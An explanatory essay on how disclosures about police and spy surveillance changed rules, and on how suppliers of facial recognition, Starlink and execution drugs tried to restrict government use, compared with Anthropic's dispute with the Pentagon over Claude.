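A cell-site simulator, often called a Stingray after one model, imitates a phone mast. Nearby phones connect to it and give it their identifying numbers, which police can use to locate a phone or learn which phones are in an area. The House Oversight Committee's *Law Enforcement Use of Cell-Site Simulation Technologies* (2016) counted 310 of these devices at the Justice Department and 124 at the Department of Homeland Security.

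Before a local police force could buy a cell-site simulator, a device that imitates a cell tower to track phones, the manufacturer had to notify the FBI and the force had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The sheriff of Erie County, New York, promised almost total secrecy, even in court filings, unless the FBI consented in writing. According to the ACLU's *NYCLU-Obtained Documents Reveal Secrecy, Lack of Court Oversight*, the FBI could also ask him to have criminal prosecutions dropped to protect the secret, so a robbery suspect might go free because a prosecutor could not explain how the police had found him.

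Daniel Rigmaiden, a tax fraud defendant in Arizona, was one of the first people to expose StingRay devices, after he worked out from his own case files that the FBI had used one to find him. Reporters and civil liberties groups then asked police forces for records. According to the ACLU, the sheriff's office in Brevard County, Florida, refused to release any, citing its nondisclosure agreement. The FBI rejected journalist Shawn Musgrave's federal records request for the agreements, and *FBI StingRay nondisclosure agreements* contains his appeal.

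But every force that had signed an agreement had its own copy. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) sued the Erie County sheriff under state law, and in 2015 Judge Patrick NeMoyer ordered him to release the agreement. MuckRock's *Full disclosure at last* quotes the judge's summary of the FBI's instructions "to conceal from the public the existence, technological capabilities, or uses" of the device.

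The sheriff's usage records were at least as damaging as the agreement, in which police had promised secrecy. His office had used Stingrays 47 times in four years and had apparently obtained a court order only once, which contradicted what he had said, according to the ACLU's *Erie County Sheriff Records Reveal Invasive Use of "Stingray" Technology*.

Congress pressed federal agencies to change their practices. The House Oversight Committee opened a bipartisan investigation in April 2015 after press reports on cell-site simulators. In September, with a public hearing approaching, the Justice Department announced that its agents would generally need a search warrant based on probable cause to use the devices. Most federal agencies had previously relied on a lower standard, such as certifying to a court that the information was relevant to an investigation. The new policy also required agents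 to tell judges how the technique worked and to delete the data they collected, at least once a day when they were looking for a known phone. The Department of Homeland Security soon adopted a similar policy.

The timing suggests that the committee's investigation hastened the new policy. The released documents mattered because they gave reporters and lawmakers facts to ask about. EPIC's *New Justice Department Policy Requires Warrants for Cell-Site Simulators* (2015) notes, for example, that the privacy group's lawsuit had produced records of the FBI using the devices without a warrant. Court rulings on warrantless use probably mattered less at this stage. In March 2016, six months after the Justice Department changed its policy, a Maryland appeals court held that police needed a warrant to use the devices.

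The federal policy, *Department of Justice Policy Guidance*, requires warrants only "as a matter of policy" and states that it creates no enforceable rights. It covers state and local police only when the department uses the device to help them. Patel (2015), in *DOJ's New Stingray Policy Is a Good Start, But It's Got Problems*, warned of large loopholes.

By the end of 2016, California, Washington, Virginia, Utah and Illinois had filled part of the gap with laws that required a warrant or a similar order, with some exceptions. A defendant in California can ask a judge to exclude evidence that police gathered in violation of the state's law, but a violation of the federal policy does not by itself give a defendant grounds to do so.

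Federal agents did not always follow the policy or the underlying statute. The policy waives the warrant requirement in "exigent circumstances", such as chasing a fleeing suspect, but the statute lets agents act before getting a court order only in a shorter list of emergencies, and Secret Service and ICE staff did not always observe this difference.

### Spyware makers and their government customers

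Commercial spyware takes over a phone or computer so that the customer can read its messages or switch on its microphone. The Italian company Hacking Team sold such software to governments and, like AI companies now, published a customer policy. It promised not to sell to countries that bodies such as the United Nations and the European Union had blacklisted.

In July 2015 a hacker published about 400 gigabytes of Hacking Team's emails, contracts and invoices. They included a 2012 invoice for €480,000 to the intelligence service of Sudan, which was under US sanctions and a UN arms embargo covering Darfur. The FBI and the US Drug Enforcement Administration were also customers. In spring 2016, Italy withdrew the company's general export licence, so it needed separate permission for sales outside the European Union. The leak was a likely reason, and so was the murder of Giulio Regeni, an Italian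 student who had recently been found dead in Egypt, where Hacking Team had customers.

The leak did not lead to a comparable rule in the United States. One came several years later, after revelations about a different company, NSO Group of Israel. In 2016 the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto found that NSO's Pegasus spyware had been used to target a human rights activist. In July 2021 a group of news organisations reported on a leaked list of more than 50,000 phone numbers that they believed NSO's customers had selected for possible surveillance. NSO denied that it was a list of Pegasus targets. That November the US Commerce Department restricted exports of American technology to the company.

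American agencies could still buy spyware themselves. The New York Times reported in January 2022 that the FBI had bought a Pegasus licence for testing. Documents the newspaper later obtained through a FOIA lawsuit showed that the FBI had come closer to using Pegasus in investigations than it had publicly acknowledged.

President Biden's executive order of March 2023 barred agencies from operational use of commercial spyware that posed significant security risks to the government or significant risks of improper use by foreign governments. Officials said at the time that spyware was known or suspected to have targeted at least 50 US government personnel abroad. These cases probably influenced the White House more than any contract did. Researchers and journalists had documented attacks on activists for years before American diplomats became victims.

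The order allows an agency to consider whether a seller has cancelled contracts with abusive customers, which gives spyware companies a reason to enforce their own terms. But it largely leaves the government to judge each product. In September 2024 ICE signed a $2 million contract with Paragon, another spyware company founded in Israel, and the government paused it for review within weeks. In January 2025 WhatsApp said that Paragon's software had targeted about 90 of its users, including journalists. ICE lifted the pause that August, while the order was still in force. Jack Poulson, who also found OpenAI's contract with Cyber Command, noticed the change in federal procurement records.

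WhatsApp sued NSO over an attack on about 1,400 users, and in 2025 a judge permanently barred NSO from targeting the service. The injunction binds NSO regardless of White House policy on spyware, but it protects only WhatsApp's users.

### City laws on police surveillance

Oakland, California, planned a centre to combine feeds from cameras, licence plate readers and other sensors across the city. In 2013 the East Bay Express, a local newspaper, reported on thousands of pages of emails released under the state's public records law. The emails showed officials discussing political protests far more than the violent crime they had cited in public. In March 2014 the city council voted to confine the centre to the port. The council later created a permanent privacy commission, and in 2018 it passed an ordinance requiring its approval before the city acquires surveillance technology.

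The emails contributed directly to the 2014 vote, because residents quoted them to the council while it was deciding whether to fund the centre. They contributed less to the ordinance four years later. By then Snowden's leaks had made surveillance a national issue, and the ACLU was promoting a model law in many cities. The Stingray agreements had a clearer effect on the ordinance, which makes any non-disclosure agreement that conflicts with it unenforceable.

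More than twenty local governments have adopted laws on police surveillance technology, and some have also limited facial recognition. Most of these laws require police to publish a policy for each technology and report on its use. New York City's law, passed in 2020, requires publication but not the council's approval.

The evidence on compliance is mixed. In 2022 the inspector general for New York's police reviewed the 36 policies the department had published. Many used the same general language, and some covered several technologies, so the department could add a new tool to an existing category without telling the public much about it. Young, Katell and Krafft studied Seattle's ordinance in *Municipal surveillance regulation and algorithmic accountability* (2019). They found that city employees in some cases did not recognise that a technology they were describing relied on algorithms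 or machine learning, so an official could comply in good faith and still leave out what an outsider most needs to know.

Some cities have since weakened these laws. San Diego amended its ordinance in 2024, before it had finished reviewing the technologies it already owned. In March that year, San Francisco's voters approved a measure that lets police try a new surveillance technology for up to a year before submitting a policy for approval. Officials found the process slow, and many San Francisco voters were worried about crime, but neither city had discovered that the published policies were wrong.

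### When disclosure changed a rule

The disclosures that led to the clearest changes included evidence of what officials did or planned to do. Erie County's records showed how often officials used the technology without a court order, and Oakland's emails showed how officials planned to use their cameras. The Stingray agreement came closer to such evidence than most contracts do, because it called for the conduct people objected to, which was concealing evidence from courts.

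The documents also reached people who had authority over the agency and a decision to make. The House committee could summon Justice Department officials to a hearing, and Oakland's council controlled the money for its surveillance centre. When Canadian phone companies published their figures, no comparable body was ready to act on them, which may help explain why Parsons found so little effect on governments.

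Change was more likely when powerful people had their own reasons to want it. Technology companies needed to win back customers after Snowden's disclosures, and the White House had diplomats to protect. Activists targeted with Pegasus had at least as strong a claim to protection but much less influence.

In most of these cases, the government could also accept the new rule without giving up the technology. The Justice Department kept its Stingrays but had to get warrants, which its agents already knew how to do. Intelligence agencies kept using FISA orders and let companies publish rough totals. Twitter lost its case for publishing exact totals, which the government believed would harm its operations.

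Documents were harder to keep secret when several people held copies. The FBI could refuse Musgrave's request, but it could not stop a New York judge from ordering a sheriff to release his copy. A classified contract held only by one company and the Pentagon is much less likely to become public this way.

Whether a rule lasted depended partly on its legal form. The reporting bands are in a federal statute and have outlasted three changes of president, while the spyware order depends on how each administration judges a product. But statutes and ordinances can also be weakened, as when San Francisco's voters loosened the city's surveillance ordinance.

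These conditions come from a few cases that people remember because something changed. Many other surveillance records have probably come out and changed nothing, so these cases can suggest what helps a disclosure succeed but not how often disclosures succeed.

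## Suppliers in other industries that restricted state customers

Before Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, suppliers of facial recognition, satellite internet and medicines had tried to stop governments from using their products for particular purposes. Enough time has passed to see whether those limits held, whether the state found a substitute and whether any law followed. Most of these companies tried to keep selling while ruling out one use or one kind of buyer, unlike Google, which gave up a contract when it withdrew from Project Maven.

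### Facial recognition and the police

IBM, Amazon and Microsoft announced limits on facial recognition within four days in June 2020, during nationwide protests over the police killing of George Floyd. The companies promised different things, though many reports treated the three announcements as one.

IBM was the first to act. On 8 June 2020 its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to members of Congress that the company "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software", according to Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020). IBM would also stop developing and researching the technology, according to Peters' *IBM will no longer offer, develop, or research facial recognition technology* (2020). The withdrawal applied to every customer, not just the police, but the words "general purpose" left room for custom work. In 2023 IBM took on a contract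 worth about £55 million to build a biometrics platform for Britain's Home Office, with functions that included matching faces for police and immigration officers. IBM said the platform was not for mass surveillance.

On 10 June 2020 Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition, its image-recognition service. It exempted organisations that used Rekognition to rescue trafficking victims and find missing children, and hoped the year would give Congress time to pass rules. In May 2021 it extended the moratorium indefinitely, according to the ACLU of Washington (2021). Amazon's service terms apply the ban only to police departments that compare faces in criminal investigations. Rekognition can also find objects in pictures, and in early 2024 the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a project to use it for tasks such as spotting weapons, which the terms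 may allow.

Microsoft followed on 11 June, when its president, Brad Smith, said it would not sell facial recognition to US police departments "until we have a national law in place grounded in human rights". He also said it had no such customers at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police* (2020). Emails that the ACLU released the following week showed that Microsoft had earlier tried to sell the technology to the Drug Enforcement Administration, a federal agency that the phrase "police departments" may not cover.

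Amazon and Microsoft appear to have kept to the literal terms of their pledges, but police still had many other suppliers, including Clearview AI, NEC, Idemia and Rank One. In January 2020 Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams for shoplifting after a faulty face match. The search used DataWorks Plus software with algorithms from NEC and Rank One, so the June pledges would not have protected him even if the companies had made them a year earlier. Smith acknowledged that the three companies' decisions would be less effective unless others did the same, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft won't sell facial recognition tech to police, echoing Amazon, and IBM*.

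Some laws came before the pledges. San Francisco banned its own agencies from using facial recognition in May 2019. Washington State passed a more permissive law in March 2020, with support from Microsoft, which employed the senator who sponsored it. Agencies there must publish a report on each system before using it, and a trained person must review any decision that seriously affects someone. Police generally need a warrant to identify people in real time or track them, except in an emergency. Suppliers must let outsiders test their systems for accuracy and bias. The ACLU of Washington opposed the bill because it wanted a moratorium.

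Microsoft was asking Congress for rules on facial recognition, which it had already helped to obtain in its home state. It had been calling for federal rules since 2018, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft's pause on facial recognition sales could speed up federal rules* (2020). According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Democrats in Congress were then proposing a police reform bill that would have limited federal officers' use of facial recognition and banned its use with body cameras. The House passed versions of the bill in 2020 and 2021, but the Senate passed neither.

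Cities and states restricted facial recognition more than suppliers did. Boston banned city use of it in June 2020, and Portland, Oregon, did so in September. Maine passed a strict statewide law in 2021. Virginia and New Orleans also adopted tight restrictions but loosened them in 2022.

It is hard to credit the companies with these laws. The ACLU had revealed Amazon's sales to police two years before the moratorium and had campaigned against them since (ACLU, 2020). San Francisco acted a year before any of the three companies. The same campaign probably influenced both the companies and the cities. Amazon did not explain its timing (Pisani, 2020, *Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology For A Year*), and some advocacy groups dismissed the moratorium as a "public relations stunt" (Thorbecke, 2020, *Advocacy groups call Amazon's 1-year ban on police use of facial recognition*).

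Amazon's pledge covered only its own software, Rekognition, so a detective trying to identify someone in a security camera picture could use Clearview instead. Boston's ordinance applied regardless of which company had made the software.

### Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX switched on Starlink, its satellite internet service, in Ukraine days after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. The Ukrainian army used it to communicate, fly drones and aim artillery, and had "no viable alternative", as Fortune (2023) put it.

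Starlink's terms of service, as quoted by the blog Mesazona (2023), described the product as "not designed or intended" for use with "offensive or defensive weaponry". Like Google's reported clause with the Pentagon, this describes the product's intended use and does not plainly forbid anything. A company may write such a sentence partly to keep its product outside arms export rules.

In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, told reporters that military communications were fine, but that SpaceX had never intended Ukraine to use Starlink "for offensive purposes", according to SpaceNews. The Express Tribune reported her as saying that using Starlink to guide drones went beyond SpaceX's agreement with the Ukrainian government, which she described as a humanitarian contract for hospitals, banks and families. Shotwell did not release the agreement, so outsiders had to rely on her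 description.

Fortune (2023) reported the former astronaut Scott Kelly's objection that defending a country against a genocidal invasion "is not an offensive capability". This is a fair reply to Shotwell, but not to the terms of service, which also mention defensive weaponry. Defense One (2023) questioned her claim that SpaceX had never meant Starlink to be "weaponized", because the company had agreed with the US Army in May 2020 to study battlefield uses for it. The agreement is awkward for SpaceX, but it doesn't prove Shotwell wrong, because an army can use a satellite link on a battlefield without steering a weapon.

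SpaceX had an advantage over most suppliers because it ran the network, so it could tell roughly where each terminal was and decide where the service worked. Shotwell said of Ukraine's drones that "there are things that we can do, and have done", according to Mezha.Media, but she would not describe the measures. In September 2022 Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, had refused a Ukrainian request to extend coverage to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. He later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Reuters reported in 2025 that he had also ordered the service shut down in part of southern Ukraine in September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

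SpaceX's limit held only at certain places and times. Ukrainian units kept fitting Starlink terminals to sea drones and heavy bomber drones. From the outside, a terminal on a drone looks much like one in a command post until the drone moves, and SpaceX could not block a whole stretch of the front without also cutting off the communications it said it accepted.

The Pentagon responded to these restrictions by buying Starlink service for Ukraine itself. It confirmed the purchase on 1 June 2023 but would not disclose the terms. The New York Times reported that the deal covered 400 to 500 new terminals and let the Pentagon decide where in Ukraine they would work. In September 2023 the US Space Force gave SpaceX a contract worth up to $70 million for Starshield, a version of the service for government customers. Musk wrote that month that Starlink should be a civilian network, and that the US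 government would own Starshield and the Pentagon would control it.

So the United States kept SpaceX as a supplier and paid it to give up some of its say over how the military used the service. Ukraine had no comparable option, and its access to those terminals now depended on the US government as well as on Musk. Senators questioned the Pentagon about Musk's power over Ukraine's war, but the change came through purchasing rather than a law on what satellite companies may refuse. By May 2026 SpaceX was also one of the Pentagon's AI suppliers.

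### Medicines used in executions

The third case comes from outside information technology, but it belongs here because the suppliers were trying to stop a state from killing people with their products, as Anthropic was with its ban on lethal autonomous warfare. The comparison concerns the suppliers' methods, not whether an execution is morally like an act of war.

The Danish company Lundbeck sold pentobarbital as a treatment for epileptic seizures. American states began to use it in executions when the anaesthetic sodium thiopental became unavailable, as the Congressional Research Service explains. Lundbeck wrote to 16 states asking them to stop, but the states ignored the request, according to the Center for Public Integrity. In June 2011 Lundbeck's chief executive, Ulf Wiinberg, said the company would keep selling the drug because patients needed it and "in the U.S., no one controls the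 end use of any medicine". The blog Death Penalty News (2011) reproduced his remarks.

Within weeks Lundbeck gained some control over the drug's distribution by shipping it directly to buyers through a single distributor, Cardinal Health, and refusing orders from prisons in states that were carrying out executions. Pharmaceutical Processing World reported that hospitals had to sign a form promising not to resell the drug or use it for capital punishment, and would lose access if they broke the promise. When Akorn bought Lundbeck's rights to the drug that December, Lundbeck made it agree to keep the drug out of executions.

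In May 2016 Pfizer restricted seven drugs to selected buyers who agreed not to resell them to prisons for lethal injections. More than 20 American and European drug makers had already imposed similar restrictions, according to WFAE (2016). Welsh-Huggins (2016) reported that every federally approved maker of a drug that states could use in executions had now barred its use for that purpose. No refusal by suppliers of facial recognition or military AI has been as complete.

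A court came close to enforcing one of these limits. In 2018 Nevada's prison service bought midazolam, a sedative made by Alvogen, from Cardinal Health for the execution of Scott Dozier. Judge Elizabeth Gonzalez barred the state from using the drug, finding that officials had acted in "bad faith" because they knew the maker prohibited this use. She refused the same protection to two other companies, Sandoz and Hikma. According to the Death Penalty Information Center, which collects research on capital punishment, Alvogen's contract with Cardinal banned such sales, while the other two had not shown that they had controls in place when Nevada bought their drugs. The maker needed to have put the limit into its contract with the distributor, not just objected publicly, much as an AI developer needs a platform partner to pass on its usage policy.

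The ruling never became a firm precedent. According to Fierce Pharma's *States say Alvogen lawsuit is part of a 'guerilla' war*, fifteen states backed Nevada and called the lawsuit part of a "guerilla war against the death penalty". Dozier then killed himself, and the Nevada Supreme Court dismissed the dispute as moot, noting that the state's supply was about to expire, the Nevada Appeal reported.

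#### How the states got round the limits

States turned to secrecy first. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Behind the Curtain* reports that thirteen states passed laws between January 2011 and August 2018 that hid information about executions. Indiana's law, passed as part of the 2017 state budget, makes the drug seller's identity confidential and inadmissible as evidence in court, according to the Indiana Office of Court Services' *State biennial budget §158 [Lethal injection drug]* (2017). Under such a law, a maker in Alvogen's position might never learn that it had grounds to sue.

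Officials argue that pharmacies making execution drugs need protection from threats. They also argue that a pharmacy might stop making the drugs if the public knew its name, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Lethal Secrecy*. In making the second argument, officials concede that publicity can stop a supplier from selling to the state, at least when the supplier is a small business that could lose other customers.

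States could still buy lethal injection drugs from other suppliers whose identities were hidden. Texas bought pentobarbital from 2019 until at least late 2023 from Rite-Away, a compounding pharmacy, which mixes medicines itself. Inspectors had cited the pharmacy more than a dozen times over safety and cleanliness, according to NPR's *Unmarked cars and secret orders* (2024). In about a year from October 2024, Texas spent over $775,000 on enough pentobarbital for up to eight executions, according to Nessuno tocchi Caino's *Texas spent $775,000 on lethal injection drugs in 1 year* (2025).

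Records requests have revealed the prices of lethal injection drugs more often than the names of the sellers. Reporters obtained the Texas figures through such a request, but the maker's name was redacted. In February 2026 a judge ordered Indiana to disclose what it had paid, after the state first refused and then released a single, heavily redacted figure. Blau sued Georgia and learned that the state had paid at least one contractor more than $1.1 million since the start of the pandemic, a period in which it carried out one execution (*This State Is Spending More on Lethal Injections*, 2026).

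Other states changed their method of execution. Alabama began executing prisoners with nitrogen gas in 2024, and South Carolina has used a firing squad. In April 2026 the US Justice Department told federal prisons to add methods such as the firing squad. The department explained in its report, quoted by Global News, that prisons should be ready "even if a specific drug is unavailable". This is unusually direct evidence that a government changed its rules to depend less on suppliers.

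The drug makers' limit still had an effect. Indiana went 15 years without an execution, largely because it could not get drugs, according to Casey Smith's *Indiana high court orders Jeffrey Weisheit executed Nov. 5* (2026). The state resumed executions in December 2024 and has spent at least $1.275 million on pentobarbital since that year. It executed Weisheit in November 2026 although some state lawmakers had urged a pause over concerns about the drug's supplier, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Jeffrey Weisheit Executed Despite Urging of Attorneys and State Lawmakers* (2026). Nationally, executions fell from 46 in 2010 to 20 in 2016, then rose above 40 in 2025. Courts and falling numbers of death sentences contributed to the decline, so the national figures are weaker evidence of the limit's effect than Indiana's 15-year gap.

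Replacement drugs may also have made some executions worse. The Death Penalty Information Center found that in 2017 witnesses reported problems such as gasping or writhing at more than 60 per cent of executions with one of these drugs, midazolam. The centre is a persistent critic of how states carry out executions, but its figure suggests that when a supplier refuses on moral grounds, the customer may turn to something less reliable. The same could happen if a military replaced a careful developer's model with a worse one.

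After drug companies restricted sales for executions, American states mostly passed laws that helped them get around the restrictions. The European Union instead began in December 2011 to require a permit to export certain anaesthetics that could be used in executions. This rule applied to every exporter in the Union, including any willing to sell for that purpose.

### How the three cases compare with AI models

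| Case | Alternative suppliers | Supplier's ability to trace use | The state's response | Legal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition, 2020 | Many, including specialists with police customers | Fairly good for a cloud account, poor for installed software | Police used other vendors | Some city and state limits, several later loosened; the federal bill failed |
| Starlink in Ukraine, 2022–23 | Almost none | Good for location, poor for purpose | The Pentagon bought the service and gained control over some terminals | New contracts, no general law |
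| Execution drugs, 2011–16 | No approved maker by 2016, but compounding pharmacies remained | Good for direct sales, poor after resale | Secrecy, other drugs and other methods | Secrecy laws in US states; export controls in the EU |

The number of alternatives explains much of the difference in how governments reacted. Police forces didn't need to pressure Amazon because they could use Clearview instead. The Pentagon had no other source for Starlink's service, so it negotiated for control. Built In's *Why Did the Pentagon Turn on Anthropic?* makes a similar argument about Claude, that governments try to force a company to change its rules only when they rely on its product and can't easily replace it.

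In February 2026 Claude was the only AI model on the US military's classified systems, so Anthropic's position resembled that of SpaceX in 2022. By May the Pentagon had eight other suppliers, which made the military AI market much more like the one for facial recognition.

*Anthropic and the Pentagon* (Schneier on Security, 2026) and *The Pentagon is making a mistake by threatening Anthropic* (Understanding AI) both argued that the Pentagon could buy from another company. The later agreements support this argument, but they also show how little Anthropic's refusal could achieve. A customer that can easily switch suppliers doesn't need to punish one for setting a limit, or to accept the limit.

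Drug makers avoided that problem for several years because nearly all of them refused to supply drugs for executions. They had little to lose, since prisons bought tiny amounts and executions threatened the companies' reputations with everyone else. AI developers have more to lose by refusing the Pentagon, a large and prestigious customer whose contracts can lead to work across the government. Competitors that accept its terms may also gain an advantage over a company that refuses.

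Drugs also run out and expire, so a prison has to keep reordering them, and its suppliers can refuse each time. A language model is not used up by answering requests, so once Anthropic has handed over a copy of Claude Gov, the Pentagon can keep using it until it is too outdated to be useful. The need for newer versions gives the developer some influence, but much less often than repeat orders give it to a pharmacist.

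An AI company usually finds it harder to tell a forbidden use from an accepted one. A maker of pentobarbital can guess why a prison in Texas orders the drug, but an AI company can't tell from an air force unit's new account whether the unit wants to summarise maintenance reports or choose targets. A developer that runs the model on its own servers could look for signs of forbidden use in the requests, much as SpaceX could see where a terminal was. It can't do so when the model runs on a classified network that it has no access to.

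Open models, such as Meta's Llama, play roughly the same role as compounding pharmacies, which can make pentobarbital without Lundbeck's help. Anyone can download and run an open model, so an army can adapt one without placing an order that its developer could refuse. Even if every large AI company refused a particular use, a military could still build a substitute, though it might be less capable and less reliable than the models those companies sell.
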